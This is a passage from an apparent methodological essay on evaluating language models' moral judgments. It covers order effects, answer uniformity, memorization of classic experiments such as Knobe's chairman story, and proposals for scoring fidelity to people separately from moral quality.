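The model's answers to the footbridge case were just as uniform but more stable. Its answer was that pushing the man is impermissible in all 1,030 runs, compared with 83% of people in the replication project, and in more than 99% of runs when the options were reversed. Assigning the model a random age, religion and education didn't produce any disagreement. Its answers matched the direction of the human asymmetry, since 36% of them permitted diverting the trolley, but they didn't reflect the minority of people who would permit the push.

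Text-davinci-003 is out of date, but newer models' ratings also vary much less than people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) had people and models rate 30 short descriptions of behavior from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). People's ratings had a standard deviation of at least 1 point for every description. GPT-4o-mini's ratings, measured over ten runs, had a standard deviation of 0.26 or less for 29 of the 30. According to Ohio State University's description of Grizzard's study, the two models tested there also used only a few of the available scores.

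More randomness doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues varied one model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and found no consistent effect on its agreement with people. They also drew each answer from one of ten models at random. The answers varied more, but not in the way people's answers do, and the average Probability Alignment Score was 0.33, compared with 0.40 for single models.

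Uniform answers rule out using a model as a substitute for a population, because people in a population disagree. They are still compatible with the model judging as a typical person does, since one person asked about the chairman 520 times would probably repeat herself. The praise answers in Park and colleagues' study are evidence against both claims, because a person who thinks the chairman deserves the highest praise doesn't decide that he deserves none when the list is reversed.

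### The same verdict with different motives

People's judgments of an action often depend on why they think someone did it. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested whether models that match people's verdicts also attribute the same motives. In their scenario, a physician learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for treatments that never took place. The physician either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a national newspaper.

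Each respondent read one version and used a six-point scale to rate the physician's character and four possible motives (duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and hostility towards the colleague). The human ratings came from two published samples of 125 and 742 people. For each sample, Wu and Dreher collected 200 responses per version from each of five models, with simulated respondents who resembled the sample in age, gender and student status.

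The models ranked the four versions much as people did. For the smaller sample, the models' average character ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95, although each correlation is based on only four averages. The table shows how average ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Respondents | Good character | Wish to help others | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
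| People (125) | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

DeepSeek-V3's character ratings come closest to people's, with a difference of only 0.11 points, so a benchmark that scored only character would count this as an excellent match. But after a report, people rated the physician's wish to help no higher and his hostility higher, while DeepSeek-V3 rated the wish to help much higher and the hostility slightly lower.

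The ratings were also related to one another differently in the models than in people. When people saw more hostility, they rated the physician's character lower, with a coefficient between −0.13 and −0.15 after accounting for the other motives. In most of the models, the coefficient was between −0.07 and 0.01. The difference from people was significant for four of the five models and narrowly missed significance for Gemini (*p* = 0.051).

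The coefficients are weaker evidence than the averages. Respondents gave all their ratings together, so the study can't show that anyone inferred a motive before judging character. The models gave the maximum score on all three questions about duty in 45% to 71% of responses, and answers crowded at the top of a scale can distort a coefficient. The study also used only one scenario, in one language. The different averages for motives are harder to explain away, because rescaling a model's ratings wouldn't turn less hostility into more.

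The same approach would help with the side-effect effect, where the competing explanations differ over what people think about the chairman. Uttich and Lombrozo's account implies that people who call the harm intentional also see the chairman as ranking profit above the environment. If a model calls the harm intentional but rates his priorities the same in both stories, it matches people's verdict without making the inference that, on this account, leads people to it. A designer can ask for the verdict and the ratings in separate conversations, so that the verdict can't influence the ratings.

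Asking the model to explain itself is easier but less reliable. Wu and Dreher point to evidence that models' explanations don't always reflect the information that influenced their answers. A better test is to change the detail the model cites as its reason and see whether its verdict changes. If a model cites the chairman's indifference, its answer should change when he deeply regrets the harm, as people's answers tend to.

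### Labels, order and irrelevant text

Oh and Demberg rejected earlier findings about models' moral judgments, using Takemoto's experiment on self-driving cars as their main example. Takemoto asked models to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", which described different people or animals dying in a crash. Oh and Demberg noticed that the program that wrote the dilemmas had distributed their features unevenly. Choosing Case 1 meant favoring the larger group in 75% of the dilemmas about numbers, and favoring pets over humans in 75% of those about species. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favor larger groups, much as humans do, and pets over humans, even if it ignored the content of the dilemmas.

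Four models answered the balanced dilemmas in 16 formats that changed the order, the labels or details such as punctuation. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent, but it gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. The smaller models did so for at most 1.3%.

Llama's consistency varied greatly with the feature being tested. For dilemmas that differed in only one feature, Oh and Demberg compared the answer to the original prompt with the answers to two reformatted prompts, and counted a change unless all three agreed. Random answers would count as a change 75% of the time. Llama's average was 70% when the dilemma was about gender, but 22% for the number of lives and 16% for humans versus pets. It had almost no stable preference about gender but a fairly stable one for saving humans. These figures don't fully support Oh and Demberg's conclusion that the models lack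 the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may be more consistent. However, the uneven dilemmas are a flaw in the test and would distort the results of any model that favors one label.

In a matched pair, a habit such as choosing the last option mostly makes the asymmetry look smaller if it affects both stories equally. In Park and colleagues' study, the habit affected praise but hardly affected blame, so changing the order of the options created a huge asymmetry. Designers need to reverse the options in both stories and examine each result before averaging them. For acts and omissions, they also need to reverse the question, because PsyPost reports a tendency to answer "no".

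Models can also react to text that has nothing to do with the question. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 60 short passages and pictures that are pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a description of a picnic or a foul smell. The researchers placed them before questions from three moral benchmarks. When one action was clearly better, unpleasant passages lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing it by an average of more than 30 percentage points.

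Much of that drop had little to do with unpleasantness, because every kind of passage made this model less likely to choose the better action. For all the models, the difference between unpleasant and neutral passages was much smaller than that drop, at little more than 10 points. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable model tested, was less affected. Compared with no passage, unpleasant passages did not significantly change its answers to ambiguous dilemmas or its judgments of other people's behavior.

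Irrelevant things influence people as well as models. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. A model that judges more harshly after reading about a foul smell may be more like a person but a worse judge. To test whether an asymmetry depends on such influences, a designer can put the same passage before both stories of a pair. If the model judges both stories more harshly by the same amount, the asymmetry is unaffected.

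### Changes that should alter the answer

Steady answers can also be a warning sign if they stay the same when a scenario's meaning changes. Schröder and colleagues took their 30 descriptions from the 464 scenarios Dillion used to find a correlation of 0.95 between people's ratings and GPT-3.5's. They altered a few letters or words in each to change its meaning, and 374 people rated either the original or the altered set. On average, people rated cutting off a village elder's beard "to shame him" −2.94 and "to shave him" 0.48. GPT-4o-mini rated them −3.90 and −3.82.

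Over all 30 descriptions, people's averages moved by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Among the models, Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on about ten million responses from psychology experiments, moved the most, by 1.25 points. The four models' correlations with people fell from between 0.97 and 0.99 on the original descriptions to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the altered ones, so their agreement with people had depended heavily on the original wording.

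Some of the altered descriptions are odd, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. A model could reasonably treat these as typing errors, although the instructions included a warning that strange words were intentional. But other altered descriptions are ordinary. People rated a campaign to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners at 2.60 and one to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners at −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini rated both at about 3.8.

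This weakness is particularly serious for matched pairs because their two cases differ by only a few words. A model that overlooks the change from "shame" to "shave" could also overlook a change from "harm" to "help". Control pairs like the one about Bill's gadget would reveal that failure.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tests more natural changes. Each dilemma is about whether to break a moral rule, and each variation adds one reason to do so, by spelling out the benefits, describing someone's suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with a relative or another close person. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, replacing the stranger raised the share who would break the rule by 12.2 percentage points. Describing suffering vividly raised it by 10.5 points, and spelling out the benefits raised it by 8.3. For most of the 22 models, spelling out the benefits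 had the largest effect, although it had the smallest effect on people.

GPT-4o-mini's answers matched people's most often on the unaltered dilemmas (65%), but the correlations between its shifts and people's were 0.28 to 0.50. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched people's answers on 35% of the dilemmas but had correlations of 0.52 for benefits and 0.61 for suffering. With 20 dilemmas, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.4, so these figures can't establish which model's shifts are most like people's. The order of the three human averages could also be partly due to chance. Still, the pattern fits *MoCa*'s finding that models weigh features differently from people.

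### Stories the model may remember

Papers about the chairman story often reprint it along with the finding that most people call the harm intentional. A language model trained on such papers may answer "intentional" to the harm story because that answer usually follows the story in them. It could do so without considering the chairman's attitude or the norm he breaks. Its answer would still correctly predict what most people say about this story, but we couldn't infer from it how the model judges other side effects.

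A model may recall which answer follows a particular text, in which case changing the wording should weaken the match. Or it may recall the general finding that people call harmful side effects intentional, and apply it to any story that resembles the chairman's. Paraphrasing can't rule out the second kind of recall, since a paraphrased story is still recognizable as the same kind of experiment.

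Liu and colleagues argue that memorization doesn't explain their results. They point to the high scores on the reworded versions of Knobe's stories. They also asked two models to identify the study. DeepSeek V3.2 identified it every time and GPT OSS 120b in 5% of runs, but their scores were nearly the same, at 0.998 and 0.997. On another famous experiment, both models usually recognized the source and still scored below 0.36. Finally, Liu and colleagues argue that memorization would raise scores, whereas the average over all studies is low.

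The low average is good evidence that memory doesn't explain why models fail on most of the studies. It provides little evidence about Knobe's study, where models match people almost perfectly, as they would if they remembered the result. Liu and colleagues add that if memory helped the models, the real gap between models and people would be larger than reported. That is true for the studies where models fail, but help from memory would also make a near-perfect match weaker evidence of human-like judgment.

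The recognition test isn't decisive either. A model can learn which answer follows a story without being able to name the author, just as people can finish a proverb without knowing where it came from. And because both models scored at the top of the scale, the scores couldn't have shown any advantage for the one that recognized the study.

The paraphrases make it unlikely that the models depend on Knobe's exact words, but the Probability Alignment Score is too coarse to reveal whether paraphrasing weakens the effect. Suppose a model answers "intentional" in 100% of runs for the original harm story and 0% for the help story, but in 70% and 30% after paraphrasing. Under the simple formula and with Knobe's group sizes, its score on the chairman story falls only from 1.00 to 0.98, although the gap between the harm and help answers shrinks from 100 percentage points to 40. Reporting that gap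 before and after paraphrasing would reveal the loss.

Designers need newly written pairs, which Wu and Dreher also recommend, to test whether a model is recalling the general finding. The 80 stories that Raimondi and colleagues used partly meet this need, because recall of the chairman text alone can't explain the gaps they found. But a model could still be applying the general finding.

The most informative new story pairs are those where people's answers depart from the well-known asymmetry, as they did for Uttich and Lombrozo's supervillain henchmen. A model that always labels harmful side effects "intentional" would still show the asymmetry there. That experiment was small, and models may have seen it in training because it has been in print since 2010. A designer would therefore have to write similar stories and put them to a larger group of people before testing any model. Collecting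 new human answers costs money, but the model's answers can't be compared with human judgment without them.

### Five checks, in order

The order matters because an asymmetry that fails an early check needs no deeper explanation.

1. Present both cases of the pair in separate conversations, so that the first answer can't influence the second. Include a control pair, and stop there if the model treats its two cases alike.
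2. Reverse the order of the options and the direction of the question. Two stories, two orders and two directions make eight prompts. With 100 runs of each, the margin of error for the gap between two prompts is at most about 14 percentage points. The asymmetry should point the same way in all four versions of the pair and be of similar size.
3. Change the wording in stages. Start with a paraphrase, continue with new stories about the same feature, and end with stories where people show no asymmetry or the opposite one. Compare the size of the gap at each stage with people's gap on the same stories. If the match survives only the paraphrase, it may come from knowledge of the published finding.
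4. Compare the spread of answers with people's on each case. For yes-or-no questions, this means the share who gave the minority answer, and for ratings, the standard deviation. A model that passes the first three checks but fails this one may still predict the typical answer. It can't replace a sample of participants.
5. Ask what the agent knew, wanted and deserves, each in its own conversation, and compare the answers with people's. Then change one of these facts in the story, for example by making the chairman deeply regret the harm, and see whether the model's verdict moves as people's does.

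## Scoring fidelity to people and moral quality separately

A model could pass all five checks and still be unsuitable for a given job. Whether reproducing a contested asymmetry counts as success depends on what the score is used for.

### What the score is for

Researchers who use a model in place of survey participants want it to answer as those participants would, mistakes included. For them, a model succeeds if it reproduces a contested asymmetry and its answers vary as much as people's do. The exaggerator reproduces the asymmetry, but it is a poor substitute for participants because it always answers "intentional" in the harm case and never in the help case.

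Other users want to predict what people will think. A lawyer may ask how jurors are likely to see a manager who knew about a harmful side effect and didn't care. She needs an accurate forecast, for instance that about four in five people would call the harm intentional. The forecast should reflect the asymmetry even if the model's own answers don't. A model that would answer "not intentional" to both chairman stories can still serve her if it correctly predicts that most people would call the harm intentional.

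When a model gives advice, reproducing a human asymmetry is a success only if the asymmetry is justified. Suppose a doctor asks whether withdrawing a treatment is worse than never starting it, when the patient's condition and wishes are the same. Informed people disagree about this. If withdrawing is worse, a model that treats the two alike misleads her. If it isn't, a model that reproduces many people's reluctance to withdraw may lead her to continue a treatment that no longer helps. Good advice may also predict how the family will react, since the doctor has to explain her decision to them, but an accurate prediction doesn't make the recommendation right.

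Few evaluations test whether a model's verdict is good separately from whether it matches a reference answer. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers and found that 52 (75%) compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' answers or expert judgments. Only 10 (15%) assessed whether a verdict was reasonable without requiring it to match a particular answer.

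### From agreement to moral quality

Designers who read agreement with people as a sign of good judgment seldom spell out why. Their argument would go roughly like this:

1. Moral questions have no accepted answer key.
2. Without one, the judgments that people share are the best available evidence of what is right.
3. So the more often a model agrees with those judgments, the better its own moral judgment probably is.

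Premise 1 is too strong for everyday cases, since nearly everyone accepts that gratuitous cruelty is wrong. It is true by definition for contested items, but it is also a reason against using the majority label as the answer key for them. Snoswell and colleagues point out that different ways of combining people's judgments give different results, and that the combined judgments can easily be inconsistent.

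Suppose three annotators agree that killing one person is permissible if and only if it saves more lives and doesn't use the victim as a means. Ana thinks a certain plan meets both conditions. Ben thinks it fails only because it uses the victim, and Cleo thinks it fails only because it won't save more lives. Two of the three therefore think the plan saves more lives, two think it doesn't use the victim, and two think it is impermissible. Together, these majority labels contradict the principle that all three annotators accept.

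The usual mathematical support for premise 2 is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right and they err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each person's chance is 40%, that figure falls to about 2%. On a contested asymmetry, people disagree about whether something nearly all respondents share, such as a wish to blame the chairman, biases their judgments. If it does, their errors aren't independent, and each person may be more likely to be wrong than right. A designer therefore has to know whether the asymmetry is an error before she can tell whether the theorem supports the majority.

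The conclusion depends on how reliable the labels are. Suppose the majority label on a yes-or-no item is right with probability *q*, and a model agrees with the label on a share *A* of the items. If the model is no more likely to agree when the label is right than when it is wrong, its expected share of right answers is:

*Aq* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *q*)

With *q* = 0.95, raising agreement from 80% to 90% raises the expected share of right answers from 77% to 86%. With *q* = 0.5, the expected share is 50% at any level of agreement. A designer who can't say which side of a dispute is right should set *q* near 0.5, and she can then learn almost nothing about moral quality from agreement on that item.

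Even when the labels are reliable, a model can agree with them for different reasons than people do. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, three frontier models matched the human majority label on 88% to 89% of items. When annotators and models judged an everyday action wrong, they also chose the principles that explained why from a list of ten that included harm, honesty and gratitude. Overlap was the number of principles that both parties chose divided by the number that either chose. It averaged 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two frontier models.

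The difference between 0.42 and 0.35 is modest, and the lower figure also includes weaker open models. But the low overlap among people shows that a shared label is weak evidence of shared reasons. Two judges who call an act wrong for different reasons may disagree about another case where only one of those reasons applies.

### The case for keeping human judgments

The argument's defenders can give up its conclusion and still have good reasons to care about what people think, including legitimacy. A model that advises millions of people has an influence that nobody voted for. If its developer replaces common moral views with the company's own, users have a reason to object even if the company's views are better argued. This objection is a serious argument about who should decide how a model behaves, but it doesn't show that the public is right. And people who told a researcher whether the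 chairman acted intentionally weren't asked what a model should tell others.

Human answers also protect a benchmark from its designer's moral theory. A designer who thinks only outcomes matter may count every difference in how acts and omissions are judged as a bias. If she has to publish people's answers next to her own answer key, readers can see where she departs from common opinion and ask her to justify the departure.

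Dentella and colleagues explain why this protection matters even for work that looks purely technical. Their commentary, which reports no new experiment, questions two assumptions behind efforts to remove cognitive biases from models. The first is that biases only do harm. Most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the figures are equivalent. Dentella and colleagues argue that such a pattern can be an error or an adaptation to a particular context. A physician may choose the positive wording to give a patient hope.

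The second assumption is that a model without biases is neutral. Dentella and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians but could turn and hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction keeps going. Neither choice is neutral, so removing the bias means choosing what the car should do instead. They consider keeping only the biases that work well in practice, but note that judging what works well already requires a view about which outcomes are better. A model with fewer biases can therefore make worse decisions if the correction removes a distinction that mattered.

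Dentella and colleagues extend this reasoning to biases that researchers have found only in models, such as the tendency to answer "no" however one phrases the question. The reasoning is much weaker here because no moral view defends the tendency itself, although correcting it leaves open which answer should change. The reasoning is strongest for contested asymmetries, where serious moral views defend the pattern that a designer wants to remove.

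Common sense is also evidence. Philosophers test principles against cases, and a principle that contradicted most of what people confidently believe would lose credibility. A benchmark designer who ignores ordinary judgments altogether has to rely on a theory that itself draws support from them. So when most people accept an asymmetry, those who reject it should bear the burden of argument. But good arguments can outweigh this evidence, and if a benchmark uses the majority label as its answer key, a model that has found a sound objection to the majority view still loses the point.

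### Asking three different questions

A designer can use separate questions to measure fidelity and quality. They can ask a model "What would most people say?" to get a prediction, "Is it right?" to get a verdict, and "What would you do?" to get a decision.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, on stories in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The crime has one of four levels of severity, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The models answered 1,296 prompts, split equally among three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether the model itself does.

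On average, the models answered that reporting is right in more than 90% of cases, and they answered equally often that they would report. But they predicted that people would report only about half the time. These predictions depended strongly on the witness's relationship to the culprit, which hardly affected the models' moral judgments. When a best friend had broken into a house, o3-mini answered that reporting him is right because it protects others and maintains justice. When asked whether people report in that situation, it answered "no" and cited loyalty. The same model can therefore look strict or lenient depending on which question the benchmark's designer chooses.

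The verdicts and the forecasts don't conflict, though the paper calls the gap between them an inconsistency that could lead to misaligned behavior. A person can believe one ought to report a violent brother and also expect that most people wouldn't.

It is unclear how well the forecasts match real behavior, as the paper acknowledges. Four annotators judged 80 of the scenarios, but according to the paper's description, they decided whether the witness *should* report the crime, not whether people do. The models' average error against these annotators is 0.227 in the main text and 0.254 in the appendix.

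For a moral benchmark, "What share of people would say that reporting is right?" is a better forecasting question than "Do people report it?", and a survey can measure that share. The second question is about behavior, while the reference answers in most moral benchmarks record people's judgments. Someone may think that reporting is right and still stay silent.

Answers about the model's own decision are the hardest to interpret. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a usable answer to only 82% of these prompts, compared with more than 99% of the others. The six models' decisions mostly followed their verdicts. The paper also tested four versions of the open model OLMo, and two of them were much less willing to report than to call reporting right (0.61 against 0.77, and 0.53 against 0.84). These answers describe a hypothetical role, since a chatbot doesn't witness burglaries. Snoswell and colleagues add that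 a model's understanding of moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will act on them. If a model is going to act for its users, designers learn more by watching what it does in a simulated task than by asking what it would do.

With the chairman stories, a designer would need to ask, in separate conversations, "What percentage of people would say that he harmed the environment intentionally?" and "Did he harm the environment intentionally?" A model that answers "82%" and "no" has made an accurate forecast and taken a side in an open dispute. A benchmark with only the second question, scored against the majority answer, would mark the model wrong.

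### Options for contested items

Unlike the forecast, the verdict on a contested item has no known answer, so a designer has several options for handling such items in the normative score.

A benchmark designer can leave contested items out of the moral-quality score. The score then depends on verdicts that hardly anyone disputes, and no model loses points for siding with a minority. But it covers the easier part of morality, while people often want advice about the harder part. The designer can also influence the results by calling an awkward item contested and removing it. To limit this, she should publish the list of contested items, with reasons, before she tests any model.

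A benchmark can also accept either answer as long as the model holds it consistently. This keeps the items in the score without choosing a side, but it requires a definition of consistency. Lee and colleagues' frame-consistent rate requires the same outcome both times, so it fails someone who coherently answers "no" twice because she thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it. For her, consistency means applying the same principle to other stories, so the benchmark needs enough stories to reveal that principle. Even then, a model that consistently applies a bad principle scores as well as one that consistently applies a good one.

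If a benchmark specifies which moral view to apply, its items have definite answers. A designer could publish one score for applying the doctrine of double effect and another for applying consequentialism, and tell the model which view to use each time. Readers can agree on whether the model applied a view correctly without accepting that view. Related tests are still uncommon. Snoswell and colleagues found that only 13 of the 69 papers (19%) examined whether users can steer a model towards a different moral outlook. However, such a score measures how well the model applies a view, not whether the view is right. There can also be different versions of the same view. Quinn and Kamm, for instance, disagree about whether the agent's intention matters, so some items would need two answer keys.

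Finally, the designer can give a model credit for recognizing that informed people disagree and for explaining what they disagree about. This suits advice well, because a user with a hard choice can then weigh the considerations herself, though a user who has to decide today may also need a recommendation. Grading explanations takes more work than matching labels. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) takes a similar approach, evaluating the process of moral reasoning as well as its outcome. The main risk is that a model can earn credit by calling everything disputed, so the benchmark has to deduct points when a model claims a dispute where there is none.

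### Consistency without better judgment

Accepting any consistent answer is the most tempting of these options, because a designer can measure consistency without knowing what is right. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) makes a related proposal to measure moral competence from structural conditions, arguing that methods based on a human ground truth don't generalize to a world of plural values.

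A model can give stable answers and still be wrong. We can measure a model's stability on a story as the chance that two runs give the same answer, which is *p*² + (1 − *p*)² if the model says "intentional" with probability *p*. Averaged over the chairman pair, the four invented models score 1 (the exaggerator), 0.68 (the copy), 0.65 (the 23/23 model) and 0.5 (the 50/50 model). A model that always answered "intentional" would also score 1, as would one that always answered "not intentional". These two models and the exaggerator disagree with one another, so at most one of the three can be right about both stories.

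In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) observed the problem in a real model. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about them from an assigned standpoint such as utilitarianism or care ethics. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs for quality of argument, and training rewarded the answers the model preferred. They hoped that learning to argue better would also make the model judge better, and then tested it on three existing benchmarks.

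| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (680 ambiguous scenarios) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the reference moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Only the first measure improved clearly. Siding with whoever tells the story is also inconsistent, because the same conflict gets opposite verdicts depending on who describes it. This affected more than two fifths of the cases both before and after training. A designer who checked only the order of the options would have found the model twice as stable after training and missed this much larger inconsistency.

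De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues got the same kind of stability without training. With four selected examples in the prompt, the original model changed its verdict in only 2.1% of the ambiguous scenarios when they swapped the order of the options. It also sided with the narrator less often (26.8%), but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. It called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, up from 5. This is a failure to expect when a benchmark gives credit for recognizing disputes without checking whether they exist.

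The experiment used one small model, trained once in each configuration, although the same pattern appeared in two variants of the training. The drop on the fables is only about three points, and each fable has a single reference moral that a reader might dispute. One clear example is enough to show that consistency can rise while judgment fails to improve, so these limits matter less for that claim than they would for a claim that greater consistency usually worsens judgment.

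A model that answers consistently within one format may also be inconsistent across formats. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered consistently within each of two moral questionnaires. But the abstract values they endorsed in one explained at most 10% of the variation in their judgments of concrete cases in the other, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Both models are old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

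Consistency is still worth measuring as a minimum requirement. A verdict that changes when the options swap places isn't evidence that the model holds any moral view. But passing that test shows only that the model has a view to evaluate.

### A score sheet with separate columns

A score sheet for the four invented models can combine three kinds of items:

- **Forecasts.** Each model estimates what percentage of people would call each of the chairman's side effects intentional.
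- **An undisputed pair.** This is the control pair about Bill's gadget, where the first killing is intentional and the second is an accident.
- **The chairman pair.** Each model gives its own verdict on both stories. The sheet flags this pair as contested.

The verdicts on the chairman pair are the same as before. For the other answers, suppose that the copy, the exaggerator and the 50/50 model all predict that people will answer as the models do. The 23/23 model instead predicts that people will differ from it, with 80% for the harm and 25% for the help. Suppose also that on the undisputed pair, the 50/50 model again splits its answers evenly and the other three are always right.

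The last two columns show the average number of correct verdicts on the chairman pair under two possible answer keys. The "split key" marks the harm as intentional and the help as not intentional, while the "symmetric key" marks both as not intentional.

| Model | Descriptive: average forecast error | Normative: undisputed pair | Contested, split key | Contested, symmetric key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
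| Copy (82/23) | 0 | 2 of 2 | 1.59 of 2 | 0.95 of 2 |
| Exaggerator (100/0) | 0.205 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 50/50 model | 0.295 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 23/23 model | 0.02 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1.54 of 2 |

Most of the common formulas gave the two symmetric models the same score, but scoring fidelity and moral quality separately clearly distinguishes them. The 23/23 model predicts people's judgments almost perfectly, gets the undisputed pair right and departs from the majority only on the contested pair. The 50/50 model predicts people's judgments badly and treats even the undisputed stories alike.

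The split key is identical to the majority labels, so a designer who publishes majority-label accuracy as a measure of moral quality has assumed, without saying so, that the asymmetry is a competence.

The model that copies people's judgments doesn't score highest under either answer key, because it reproduces the public's disagreement. That is a flaw in a model that gives advice, but it is useful when researchers want to simulate participants. Those researchers would need another column of scores, comparing people's answers with the model's when the prompt asks it to answer as a participant.

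Other keys are possible. If foreseeing an effect were enough to make it intentional, the correct answer to both chairman stories would be "intentional", and the 23/23 model would average only 0.46 out of 2. The sheet should therefore include the models' raw shares for contested items, so that readers can apply keys the designer didn't think of.

A normative column needs far more than one undisputed pair. UAB Reporter (2026) describes a plan by the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others to test whether models respond to relevant considerations and ignore irrelevant ones. For example, planning a surprise party can excuse lying to one's spouse, but the day of the week can't. Designers can tell which of these changes to a story should alter the verdict without settling any philosophical dispute, so they can use such pairs to test whether a model changes its verdict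 when, and only when, it should.

### If users combine the columns

An obvious objection is that users will combine the two scores anyway, because leaderboards rank models by one number and readers in a hurry will average the scores themselves.

Combining the sheet's descriptive and normative columns into one score does limited harm, because neither column depends on the model's own verdict about a contested item. Suppose a reader subtracts each model's forecast error from 1 and averages the result with its share of right answers on the undisputed pair. The copy gets 1.00, the 23/23 model 0.99, the exaggerator 0.90 and the 50/50 model 0.60. The 23/23 model loses 0.01 for its slightly inaccurate forecast and nothing for rejecting the asymmetry.

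If the designer had included the chairman pair in the normative total, the choice of key would decide the ranking. The copy would come first under the split key, with 0.95 to the 23/23 model's 0.87, but the 23/23 model would come first under the symmetric key, with 0.93 to the copy's 0.87. Nobody who saw only the merged number would know that the ranking depended on the key.

Averaging a model's score for predicting people's responses with its score for moral quality can hide bad judgment, even when contested items are left out. A model that predicts people perfectly but gets only half of the undisputed items right averages 0.75, and so does a model that gets every undisputed item right but scores 0.5 on prediction. The first would be dangerous as an adviser, while the second would only be bad at predicting those responses. A designer who expects readers to average the two scores can leave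 a model out of the ranking for advice unless it gets nearly all the undisputed items right, so that good prediction can't make up for bad judgment.

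## Using considered or expert judgments as the baseline

A designer who wants a normative score for contested pairs needs a better reference than people's first answers. She can collect a *reflective baseline*, the judgments people give after comparing the cases, hearing reasons and having a chance to revise. She can also use an *expert baseline*, for which people trained in moral philosophy judge the cases or write the criteria for grading a model's reasoning. Both cost much more than a simple survey, and people can still be wrong after careful thought or years of training.

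### Considered judgments and reflective equilibrium

John Rawls gave the best-known account of how reflection can improve moral judgments in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He starts from *considered judgments*, which we make under conditions that favor good judgment, and excludes those we make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when we stand to gain from one of the answers. We then look for principles that account for the considered judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, we can revise either. Once they fit together, we have reached *reflective equilibrium*, at least until a new case or argument disturbs it.

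Someone might think it is permissible to turn the trolley in Switch but wrong to push the man in Footbridge. The principle "save as many people as possible" fits her first judgment but conflicts with her second. She could change her mind about pushing or look for another principle. The doctrine of double effect fits both judgments, but it also seems to rule out turning the trolley in Loop, where the trolley stops only because it hits the worker. If she thinks turning it there is permissible, she still has to revise a judgment or find a different principle.

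Norman Daniels (1979), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics*, distinguishes narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person only makes her own judgments and the principles behind them consistent. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles and the philosophical arguments for and against them. The wide version suits a benchmark better, because someone who never hears an objection may only make her first reactions more consistent.

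A coherent moral view can still be terrible. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?*, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) imagine a person whose considered judgments include a duty to kill someone at random now and then. He could reach equilibrium by bringing his principles into line with that judgment. One person like this would hardly affect a benchmark that averages over hundreds of people, but a bias that nearly everyone shares might survive their reflection. A reflective baseline therefore shows which asymmetries people are prepared to defend, and this is better evidence than their first answers, but it doesn't prove that those asymmetries are justified.

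### Collecting a reflective baseline

Reflection of this kind can take a philosopher years, and a study has perhaps half an hour per participant. A designer could use that time as follows:

1. Participants judge both cases of the pair, in random order and with unrelated questions in between.
2. They see the two cases side by side, with the difference marked, and say whether it justifies different answers.
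3. They read a short argument for treating the cases differently and an equally long one for treating them alike, again in random order. For acts and omissions, these could be Quinn's argument about a person's say over his own body and Spranca, Minsk and Baron's argument that the intention and the harm are the same.
4. They can change either answer, both or neither, and they explain their decision.
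5. The researchers record the first and the final answers. A week later, they give the same people a new pair about the same feature, to see whether people changed their minds about the feature or only about one story.

The procedure itself can influence people's answers. Participants may want to defend an answer they have already given, and asking them whether a difference is justified may suggest that it isn't. The designer can measure the first effect by letting half the participants start at step 2, and the second by giving a separate group the same chance to revise without the side-by-side question or the arguments. If that group changes its answers just as much, the reflection didn't cause the changes in the main group.

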